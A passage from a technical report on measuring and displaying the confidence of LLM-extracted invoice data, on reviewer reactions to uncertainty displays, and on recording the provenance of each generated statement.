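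Even the 0.6 is only the probability that this token comes next, not the probability that payment is due on 2 April. Without the contract, the model might give "02" a probability of 0.99 because it follows from the invoice's 30-day term, but the date would be no more likely to be right. Kumar points to the same problem with bad scans, where a model can copy misread characters with high probability. In free text, a claim that is likely to be right can get a low probability because equally natural ways of stating it, such as "due on 2 April" and "payable by 2 April", split the probability between them.

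Constrained decoding can also inflate the score. In the earlier example, blocking UNCLEAR raised MATCHES_ORDER from 0.3 to 0.6 without any new evidence about the order. Scores from different models also don't share a scale. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, measured confidence by a margin in log-probability. Larger margins went with higher accuracy in every model family, but the useful range differed almost tenfold between families. A firm that changed models would have to set its thresholds again.

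In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true, and the probability of the token "true" is used as the confidence score. This is the right question, but the same model is still answering it. In Tao and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, P(True) had an AUC of 0.493, compared with 0.712 for ordinary token probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated samples

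Another method runs the model several times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that agree as the score. If 14 of 20 runs return 2 April, the score is 0.70. This measures how stable the answer is. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and Kumar notes that they give only six possible scores, which is too few for fine ranking.

For free text, software has to recognize different wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, typically with an entailment model, and then calculating

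*H* = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c

where *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*. If ten answers all give 2 April in different words, there is one group and *H* is 0. If seven give 2 April and three give 17 April, *H* is about 0.61. In Tao and colleagues' comparison this approach did best on average, but it required multiple answers to each question. For a date field in a fixed format, counting identical values is enough.

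The runs can all return the same error because they share the same model, prompt and documents. If the prompt leads the model to ignore the contract, it may return 2 April in all 20 runs, which gives a score of 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that consistent errors stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. Checking agreement among samples may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

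A second model may help because, according to the same paper, these repeated errors often differ between models. But they don't always differ. Sánchez compared which questions six companies' models got wrong and found a positive correlation, averaging 0.43 with the original grader and 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grading. The second model may also be a poor judge. When GPT-5.5 checked other models' answers to Choi and colleagues' image questions, it accepted 84% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

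### A separately trained predictor

A firm with enough checked records can train a separate program to predict whether each field is right. Kumar's program uses 40 signals, including token probabilities, image sharpness and the OCR software's confidence score. It also compares two readings by the same LLM. The prompt for one lists each field by name, and the LLM tends to produce values for missing fields. The prompt for the other requests whatever values the document contains, and the LLM tends to overlook inconspicuous ones.

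The table shows the results on 267 fields from real invoices.

| Source of the score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | 24.5 points |
| Stated percentage | 0.692 | 16.3 points |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 7.5 points |
| Trained predictor | 0.928 | 19.9 points |
| Trained predictor, recalibrated | 0.926 | 3.4 points |

Agreement among samples was much better calibrated than the raw predictor but much worse at ranking. Recalibrating the predictor then removed most of its calibration error while barely worsening its ranking. Kumar works for a company that sells financial software, the test set is small, and GPT-4o was the only LLM, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

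The predictor's output estimates the chance that a field is right in documents like those it learned from. It needed 1,072 checked fields for training, as well as the OCR and the second reading. The OCR signals alone had an AUC of 0.896, which suggests that many of the errors came from text that was hard to read. The predictor fails when an error doesn't affect its signals. The invoice's 30-day term could be legible and both readings could agree on it, so such a predictor would probably give the wrong due date a high score.

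A predictor can use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the activations, almost unrelated to the signal behind the model's stated percentage. The models' internal estimates were evidently better than their stated ones. Customers of commercial models usually can't use this method because providers don't give them the activations.

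### Moving to a different task

Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. When Kumar applied the invoice predictor to receipts without retraining, its AUC fell only to 0.858, but its ECE was 23.7 points. Recalibrating on checked receipts cut the ECE to 2.5 points. Ranking may carry over because blurred text makes errors more likely in any document, but the error rate at a given amount of blur depends on the documents and the fields.

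The same model can be overconfident on one kind of task and underconfident on another. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. A firm that had tested a model's confidence scores for reading invoice totals would therefore still need a separate test for choosing payment terms, even with the same model and invoices.

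### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a score. The set contains the right answer at a rate the firm chooses in advance, such as 90%. For due dates, a simple version works as follows:

1. Take 99 past invoices whose correct due dates are known, and run the model 20 times on each.
2. For each invoice, calculate 1 minus the share of runs that returned the correct date. A high number means that the model did badly.
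3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The position is 0.9 × (99 + 1).
4. For a new invoice, keep every date for which 1 minus its share of the runs is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so a date must appear in at least 15% of the runs to be included. If 14 runs on the invented invoice return 2 April, five return 17 April and one returns something else, the set is {2 April, 17 April}. That would be more useful than a single date marked 0.70, because the reviewer could see both candidates and look for why they differ.

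The 90% guarantee is an average over all invoices, so it can hold even when the sets fail on more than half of the difficult ones. Among 1,000 invoices, the sets could reach exactly 90% by containing the right date for 855 of 900 routine invoices but only 45 of the 100 whose terms conflict with a contract.

The method needs checked records and, in this version, 20 runs per invoice. It also can't make up for a model that never finds the right answer. If all 20 runs missed the correct date on 15 of the 99 past invoices, the 90th smallest number would be 1. Every possible date would then qualify, so the set would be valid but useless.

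The guarantee holds only if the past invoices and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Random draws from one unchanging stream of invoices meet this condition. The condition fails if the firm signs contracts with new payment terms, takes on suppliers with unfamiliar layouts or switches to another model after calculating the threshold. It can also fail if the 99 invoices come only from cases that reviewers found suspicious, since those are probably harder than the rest. The software would still label its sets 90% in all these cases, so the firm has to keep checking a random sample of new invoices to see how often the sets contain the right date.

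## How reviewers respond to displayed uncertainty

Even a well-tested confidence score helps only if the reviewer understands it and checks the right records. The invented record shows uncertainty as a number, 0.95, but software could also show it as a word, a colour or a sentence. In experiments, some of these displays made people more careful, while others made them check less or agree with the AI more often.

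### Six ways to show one doubt

Suppose again that the model reads the invented invoice 20 times, and 14 of the runs return 2 April as the due date.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2 April 2026 (70%) | Doesn't show what the 70% is a share of |
| Range | 2 to 17 April 2026 | Suggests that the dates in between are possible |
| Frequency | 14 of 20 runs gave 2 April | Sounds like a success rate but counts only agreement |
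| Verbal hedge | Probably 2 April 2026 | People understand "probably" differently |
| Colour highlight | 2 April 2026, with the "2" in red | Makes everything unmarked look safe |
| Plain statement | The invoice allows 30 days, the contract 45 | Covers only the doubts that the software found |

Only the plain statement gives the reviewer something to look up. The other forms show how much doubt there is, but not where it comes from.

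A range can also describe the probability itself, for example 77–87% instead of 82% when the firm has checked only 200 records. Using a frequency requires the designer to decide what to count, so "Of the last 200 records marked 0.95, 164 were correct" has a definite meaning that 0.95 alone lacks.

There is less evidence on ranges and frequencies than on percentages and hedges. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of house valuation that used quantile dot plots, which show the possible prices as a set of equally probable dots. The plots made people slow down and think more analytically. This finding may not apply to a due date with only two candidates, since a house price could fall anywhere in a range.

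### What people read into a percentage or a word

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, aged 16 to 29, about confidence displays. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its work, which would give a reviewer no reason to check the result against its source. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

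Words leave at least as much room for interpretation. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people apparently relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 84% of those that included "most likely", the same rate as for "I am sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be a difference of only four people. People relied on just 4% of answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain. People seem to agree on which phrases are warnings but not on how to rank the rest.

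The same pattern appears in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025). Three people per language sorted models' phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. The raters mostly agreed about weak phrases and disagreed about whether others were moderate or strong.

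The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. In the main experiment, bilingual participants (45 for each of French, German and Japanese) saw difficult geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, half in English and half in their other language. They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so a literal Japanese translation of "I think it's" would have been a weaker warning than the English.

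Rathi and colleagues use these rates to calculate an "overreliance risk" of 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 11.7% in Japanese, multiplying the reliance rate by the share of the model's strongly worded answers that were wrong. Nobody observed people accepting wrong answers at these rates. The reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o is an old model. The finding about hedges doesn't depend on this calculation, and it gives a firm with offices in several countries good reason to test each translation of a warning.

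### Probability and strength of evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, limits these misunderstandings by giving its terms fixed meanings. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. These definitions help only readers who know them, so a firm that borrowed the terms would help its readers by printing the numbers beside them.

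The IPCC also rates the strength of the evidence, on a scale from very low to very high confidence. The rating depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. The same probability can come with different levels of confidence. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can be very confident that the probability of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about a dispute might give each side a 50% chance of being right, but with very low confidence.

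The distinction affects what an invoice reviewer should do. Suppose the software shows 70% for a due date because the model read the contract and found its payment clause ambiguous. Reading more documents won't help, and the reviewer needs a decision from whoever manages the contract. If the software shows 70% because the model didn't have the contract, opening it may settle the date in a minute. The record's 0.95 combines probability and evidence in one number, so the reviewer can't tell which situation applies.

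### Less trust or better judgement

A display that makes people agree with an AI less often has not necessarily made them better at finding its errors. Let *a*_R be the share of right answers that people accept and *a*_W the share of wrong answers that they accept. If half the AI's answers are wrong, as in several of these experiments, and each question has only two possible answers, then

agreement = (*a*_R + *a*_W) / 2

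accuracy = (*a*_R + 1 − *a*_W) / 2

If a warning lowers both shares by 10 points, agreement falls by 10 points and accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy improves only if the gap between *a*_R and *a*_W widens. General suspicion does more harm when the AI is usually right. If 10% of answers were wrong, the same drop in both shares would lower accuracy by 8 points. In accounts payable, the harm would mostly be correct invoices waiting for an unnecessary check.

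*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

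In the study, 301 participants read a model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording instead reflected the model's internal confidence, participants overestimated accuracy less. They also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the hedges showed which answers were doubtful.

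In a 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of whom had help from a fictional AI system whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the AI's answers also began with a hedge. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was more likely to be wrong.

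| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy, while general hedges had no statistically significant effect. If the figures are treated as simple averages, the formulas above imply that people accepted about 67% of wrong answers without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges, and more than 90% of right answers in both cases. This estimate is rough because the figures come from statistical models, but it is consistent with the researchers' exploratory analysis, in which they attributed the improvement to less overreliance on wrong answers.

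Although the hedges were random, they improved people's judgement, probably by prompting them to look for information elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), so the hedges may have made them more careful in general.

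Even so, the first-person group did no better than people without AI. They also had less desire to use the system again, which matters more for a product than for an experiment. The test is three years old, and people may react differently to a hedge from an AI system they use every day.

Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

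### How much detail to show

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They divided 192 people into four equal groups, all of which saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini to eight hard medical questions. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

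- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Participants could open the linked sources or search the web before they answered.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
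|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people trusted it more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the shading gave local reassurance, which seems plausible because a few red words leave most of the text unmarked. Participants were divided about the shading, and some called it "visual noise".

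Showing uncertainty scores on reasoning steps changed what people checked. Compared with the group that saw no uncertainty information, link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8% and web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. The exact click figures may be unreliable, because elsewhere the paper gives them a confidence interval that extends above 100%. Agreement didn't rise, and participants became less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram with these scores as a substitute for outside checking.

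No display significantly changed accuracy. The gap between right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly between groups, so the table isn't good evidence that a single score harms judgement, even though the single score looks worst in it.

The displays differed in their graphics and the source of their scores as well as in their amount of detail. The shading used token probabilities, the bar used a percentage that the model stated, and the diagram used stated percentages that the researchers then adjusted. The researchers argue, fairly, that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, but this makes it impossible to tell whether the scores, the diagram or the detail reduced checking. They also didn't select the answers for the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and better calibrated estimates might have had different effects.

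The participants were lay people, because the researchers excluded anyone with a medical job. The questions were hard to answer even with a search, which may be why less checking did not lower accuracy. One person reported careful checking and great confidence but got only half the questions right. A clerk with the contract on file can find the answer much more easily, so a display that discouraged the clerk from opening the contract would probably do more damage.

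### Labels that don't match the answer

Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a confidence bubble, source icons alone, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or none of these. The researchers varied the stated confidence separately from whether the answer was right.

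Among people who saw some expression of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. Even answers marked as low confidence were rated well above the middle of the scale.

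The choice of display mattered little. Labels such as "high" received the highest trust ratings in the experiment and percentages the lowest, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels. The difference was small, and several ratings were often no different from those for the answer with no indicator.

The participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The display they had seen no longer made a significant difference, though trust fell more on average among people who had seen high confidence. Someone who finds a wrong total beside a confidence score of 0.95 may well ignore the next score, even if it is low and justified.

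This experiment measured participants' opinions about a screenshot. They did not have to act on the answer and could not look anything up, so the experiment can't show whether an uncertainty display would help reviewers catch more errors.

### Warnings everywhere and errors without one

Every major LLM platform displays a notice that AI can make mistakes. Such notices may do some good, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about an LLM's limitations reduced excessive trust. But a notice that is the same on every invoice doesn't help the reviewer choose which invoices to check. A "low confidence" label on nearly every record would have the same weakness, even if each label were justified.

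Selective warnings create a different problem. Reviewers may assume that a record without a warning is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records contain an error, and a reviewer without warnings catches 40 of them. Software then marks 30 of the 100 wrong records, and the reviewer catches 27 of those. If the reviewer still catches 40% of the other 70, the total rises to 55. If the reviewer checks unmarked records less carefully because they seem safe, and catches only 20% of the 70, the total is 41.

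Some evidence supports this effect, although none of these experiments tested it directly. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on plainly stated answers even more than on answers that expressed certainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw general hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. But the figure was 79.5% among people who saw first-person hedges, so the effect may depend on the wording or be noise.

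In the invented record, the main danger is an error that carries no warning. A model that does not use the contract can return the wrong date, 2 April, consistently and with high probability, so a display based on consistency or probability would not flag it.

### Rewriting the 0.95

A more useful message would replace the score with the doubtful field, the reason for doubt and the document that would settle it:

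> **The due date needs checking.** The model used the invoice's 30-day term, which gives 2 April 2026. The contract's payment clause has a 45-day term, which gives 17 April.

The software can't derive this message from the model's confidence. It has to search for the contract, extract its payment term and compare that with the invoice's. As with reason codes, the software should fill in the values itself instead of leaving that to the model. If it finds no contract, the message can still be specific: "No contract found for this supplier. The date assumes the invoice's 30-day term."

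The total and the approval need separate messages. The first would point to the charges on the invoice, and the second to a delivery note for the third unit. The three messages take longer to read than 0.95, but each gives the reviewer something specific to check.

A line about what the software did not check, such as delivery notes, should appear only where the omission matters, or it will become another blanket warning.

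The firm could keep a percentage if it has tested the figure and shows what it counts. For this invoice, the two payment terms would still be more useful, because most of the invoices used to calculate the percentage presumably had no conflicting contract.

### Which parts researchers have tested

None of the experiments above tested a message like this one on people who review documents for a living. The closest evidence covers the message's parts separately.

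| Part of the message | Closest test | Result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful field | Villavicencio and colleagues' shaded words | More agreement, no gain in accuracy | Shading marked improbable words, not fields that had failed a check |
| Reason for doubt | Warren and colleagues' source icons with a sentence about confidence | Highest ratings for giving enough information to judge the answer | Ratings of a screenshot, not decisions |
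| Document to open | Kim and colleagues' hedges beside linked sources | More web searches after first-person hedges, no clear change in link clicks | The hedge didn't point to a particular source |

The sentences shown to people in Warren and colleagues' study came closest to giving a reason for the uncertainty. In one low-confidence version, people read that few sources listed the same gardening instructions and that they should double-check. But the sentence didn't identify which instruction was in doubt, and it appeared beside both right and wrong answers.

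Which parts of an output are highlighted may matter more than whether anything is highlighted. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster. Those highlights predicted where a person would have to act, so they are more like highlighting a due date that failed a check than highlighting an improbable word.

The case for the message therefore rests partly on an untested inference that people will use a specific doubt better than a general one when the evidence is easy to reach. In its design guidance, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them in context with a system's actual users. A firm could do this with past invoices whose correct values it knows. Some clerks would see the score and others the message, and both groups would review the same mix of correct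 and incorrect records, including errors that trigger no message. The firm should count both the correct records that clerks reject and the incorrect ones they accept, and record how often they open the contract.

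## Keeping source facts, generated inference and provenance apart

Suppose the system adds this sentence to the invented record: "Under the agreed terms, payment is due on 2 April 2026." A reviewer would probably read it as one fact, but it combines a source fact (the invoice's 30-day term), the model's inference that this was the agreed term, and a calculation. It also omits the doubt raised by the contract's 45-day term, and the reviewer can only accept or reject the sentence as a whole.

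Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. If a report mentions a truck carrying missiles, an official needs to know whether someone saw the missiles or an analyst inferred them from the type of truck. The official can usually ask the analyst afterwards. Asking a model is less useful, because it would generate a new explanation that may not match what it did. So when the system produces a statement, it has to record whether the statement came from a source or the model inferred it.

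### A record for each statement

A statement here means the smallest piece of text that a reviewer could accept while rejecting the text next to it. "Payment is due on 2 April because the invoice allows 30 days" contains two statements, since the 30-day term is correct but the due date may be wrong.

The table lists what to store for each statement and maps each field to PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard. PROV divides a statement's history into entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a statement. An activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible.

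| Field | What it holds | Place in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One statement | Entity |
| Type | Quotation, summary, calculation, inference or not found | Attribute of the statement |
| Source | Document, version and exact location | Entity that the activity used |
| Transformation | What turned the source into the statement, such as copying or adding days | Activity |
| Model version | The model or program that did this | Agent |
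| Uncertainty | How doubtful the statement is, and what the doubt is about | Attribute of the statement |
| Reviewer's decision | Accepted, corrected or rejected, by whom and when | Activity, with the reviewer as agent |

Several of these fields resemble a proposal for medical research in *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues, 2026), which would give every value extracted from a paper a status: verbatim, normalized, calculated, model-inferred or human-added. One of its examples is a Covid-19 vaccine trial. The published report gives an efficacy of 95.0%, so that figure is verbatim. The vaccine group had 8 cases and the placebo group had 162. If the groups were about the same size, 1 − 8/162 also gives about 95%, but that figure is calculated. The agreement is reassuring only if the record shows that the two figures came from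 different sources.

Babaiha and colleagues also track the source version separately from the extraction software version. If the supplier reissues the invoice, only the source version changes. If the firm discovers that one version of its model often misreads dates, it can look up every statement that version produced.

The framework also distinguishes several kinds of blank, including "not reported in the source", "not extracted" and "extraction failed", which a single null value would merge. It is a research agenda, and nobody has tested it as a complete system.

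*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) applies PROV to the arguments that AI drafts for official decisions. Every AI-generated statement must link to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits. An auditor could follow these links from a payment back to the reviewer who approved it, the model that proposed it and the retrieved page the model used.

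In Moghaddam's design, a program also rejects any claim that has no link to evidence, unless the claim is labeled "assumption" and goes to a person for approval. The program checks only that a link to permitted evidence exists, so Moghaddam's conclusion that unsupported claims cannot enter the final record without review is too strong. The claim that the 30-day term governs would pass with a link to the invoice, and only a test of citation support could show that the invoice doesn't establish it. The rule is still useful because it distinguishes claims with no source from the others. Moghaddam illustrates the design with worked examples but does not test it on real decisions.

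### The invoice record, rebuilt

In this format, the invented record becomes twelve statements. The table leaves out the versions, uncertainty and reviewer's decision to save space.

| No. | Statement | Type | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice date: "3 March 2026" | Quotation | Invoice, page 1 |
| 2 | Invoice: "Payment due within 30 days" | Quotation | Invoice, page 1 |
| 3 | Contract: "Payment term: 45 days" | Quotation | Contract, payment clause |
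| 4 | 30 days after 3 March 2026 is 2 April 2026 | Calculation | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 45 days after 3 March 2026 is 17 April 2026 | Calculation | 1, 3 |
| 6 | The contract's 45 days run from the invoice date | Inference, needs a decision | No source found |
| 7 | The contract's term governs, so payment is due on 17 April | Inference, needs a decision | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 8 | Invoice: "Total €1,840" | Quotation | Invoice, page 1 |
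| 9 | Invoice: "3 units" | Quotation | Invoice, page 1 |
| 10 | Purchase order: "2 units" | Quotation | Purchase order |
| 11 | No delivery note in the purchasing system | Not found | Search of the system |
| 12 | Hold the payment until someone confirms the third unit | Inference, needs a decision | 9, 10, 11 |

Both payment terms are source facts, even though they disagree, and both dates are calculated correctly. The disagreement matters only in statement 7, where someone has to choose between the two terms.

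Statement 6 is easy to overlook. If the 45 days run from the day the invoice arrived, and it arrived on 5 March, payment is due on 19 April. The arithmetic in statement 5 would still be correct, but its result would not be the due date. If the record had only labelled 17 April "calculated", reviewers could not have seen that the date depended on an assumption about when the 45 days start.

The last column also lets software work out the effects of a correction. Suppose the reviewer opens the contract and finds that the term is 60 days. Software can correct statement 3, change the date in statement 5 to 2 May and return statement 7 to the reviewer. It can leave statement 4 unchanged because the date in that statement doesn't depend on the contract.

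### A misread page and an outdated document

The uncertainty field records what is in doubt, because a misread page and an outdated document need different remedies. Suppose the contract is a poor scan and there is a 70% chance that the software read "45" correctly, but the firm is 99% sure that this is the current contract. In another case, the scan is sharp and the software is 99% likely to have read it correctly, but there may have been an amendment last autumn, so there is only a 70% chance that the term still applies.

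If the two doubts are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives about 69% in both cases. Checking the original page would settle the first doubt, but only whoever manages the contract could settle the second.

Babaiha and colleagues make a similar distinction for research data. They describe a program that measured the bars in published charts and got 81.2% of the values within 5% of the values people had recorded. The uncertainty there is about whether the program read the chart correctly, even if the study behind it is excellent. Software can also copy a number perfectly from a study that was too small to support it. They therefore recommend reporting separately whether a value appears in the source, whether the software attached it to the right thing and whether it is plausible, without combining the answers into a quality score.

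An inference can be doubtful even when the documents are current and the software has read them correctly. For example, two different payment terms might both be clear, while the firms disagree about which one they agreed to. Doubt can therefore be about the reading, the source or the inference. Any doubt about an input also applies to calculations that use it.

### Letting software copy the values

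One way to keep copied values accurate is to stop the model from writing them. In a method called SymGen, the model writes symbolic references, which are the names of fields in the data it received, and software replaces each name with the value. For the invoice, the model might write:

`The supplier asks for {invoice.total} within {invoice.payment_days} days.`

Software would then fill in €1,840 and 30. The model can't swap two digits of a total it never writes, and each value can link back to its field.

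The model can still choose the wrong field, such as the unit price, or put the right value in a false sentence. For example, "The contract requires payment within `{invoice.payment_days}` days" would copy the 30 correctly from the invoice but make a false claim about the contract. The values also have to be in named fields already. For a scanned invoice, an earlier step has to read the page, and the references would reproduce any misreading.

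For text that isn't in named fields, a system can require the model to supply the exact words that support each statement. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this with an AI agent that answers questions about pictures, using tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For every sentence of its answer, the agent names the supporting tool call, gives the evidence and labels the sentence's relation to that evidence as quotation, compression (a summary) or inference.

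The instructions for creating the training examples require the supporting text to be an exact substring of the tool's output, but the paper describes an LLM judge for checking whether the text is authentic. That is a strange choice for tools that return text, because a string search would give the same answer every time with very little computation.

After learning from the examples, the agent went through a second stage of training with rewards. The reward was zero if the final answer was wrong or if any part of the provenance failed a check. Otherwise it was

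reward = 1 + 0.5 × (share of tool calls that the answer validly cites)

The second stage raised the share of answers whose provenance passed every check from 77.5% to 93.6%. It also reduced tool calls on the test questions from 4,034 to 3,486, because calls that the answer didn't cite lowered the reward.

One question was when a motorcycle manufacturer shown in a picture first entered racing. Before the second stage, the agent described the picture, ran text recognition and searched the web. A log of tool calls would have listed all three steps, but the provenance showed that the answer didn't rest on the text recognition, because no sentence cited it. After the second stage, the agent skipped text recognition.

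Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot prove the model used the evidence it cites. The training examples may encourage tidy explanations, because the model that wrote them already had the correct answer.

*TRACER* also gives arithmetic and judgement the same label. In its dataset, about a quarter of the inferences (2,080 of 8,364) cite the calculator. An invoice reviewer needs to treat "45 days after 3 March is 17 April" differently from "the contract's term governs", so a separate type for calculations makes sense.

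### Asking the model to label its own sentences

Yu and colleagues don't report results for each label, but Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in an earlier paper, *GenProve*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions from several documents. After each sentence, the model cites the source sentences it used and labels each link as quotation, compression or inference. Three experts rated the provenance from GenProve and 14 other models for 200 questions on a scale from 0 to 5.

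| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.16 looks worse than it is, because a model scored zero for inference if the reference answer contained an inference and the model's answer had none labelled as one. Gemini may have labelled its inferences as quotations or summaries, which would mislead a reviewer, or it may have answered without making any. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. But all 15 models did best on quotations, which are also the easiest for software to check without a model's help.

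GenProve was much better at finding the right document than at finding the right sentence and labeling how it had used that sentence. On a score that penalizes both missing and surplus citations, it reached 92 out of 100 for documents. It reached 51, still the best of any model tested, when the source sentence and the label also had to match the reference.

A schema check would not have revealed these errors. GenProve and Llama-3.1-8B both wrote their labels in the correct format in 99.85% of answers, although Llama-3.1-8B's score for choosing the right sentence and label was only 20.

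The paper also defines quotation inconsistently. One part allows a close paraphrase, while the instructions for the human annotators allow only minor grammatical changes. On an invoice, the difference could cost money. "Payment due within 30 days of the invoice date" is a close paraphrase of "Payment due within 30 days", but it adds a starting date that the invoice doesn't give. The quotation label should apply only to exact words.

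GenProve also has no label for an unsupported statement. Wei and colleagues took their labels from an earlier scheme but dropped its fourth category, "Other", because it was rare and vague. That makes sense for training, but in use it has the same weakness as a required field that doesn't allow a null.

### Labels that software can assign

Software can label every statement as an inference at first and change the label only when a check succeeds, so a firm doesn't have to trust the model's own labels.

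| Label | Who can assign it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Software, by finding the exact words at the stated location | Whether the surrounding text changes their meaning |
| Calculation | Software, by repeating it from the listed inputs | Whether it was the right calculation to do |
| Not found | Software, for a search that it ran | Whether the document exists somewhere else |
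| Summary | A person, perhaps with an LLM's help | Whether the person missed an omission |
| Inference | Software, when nothing else fits | Whether the inference is sound |
| Source and model versions | Software, from its logs | Whether a newer source exists |
| Subject of the doubt | Software for poor scans, a person for most other cases | Doubts that nobody has thought of |

Suppose the model labels "Payment is due on 2 April 2026" as a quotation. Those words aren't in the invoice, so the software changes the label to inference. The software should also reject the label "calculation", because the claim that payment is due goes beyond the arithmetic. Only a formula with listed inputs, such as "3 March 2026 + 30 days", should qualify as a calculation. The software can write the sentence that accompanies the formula.

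This approach will label some harmless rewording as inference and send the reviewer a few statements that don't need attention. That seems better than presenting the model's inference as the supplier's words.

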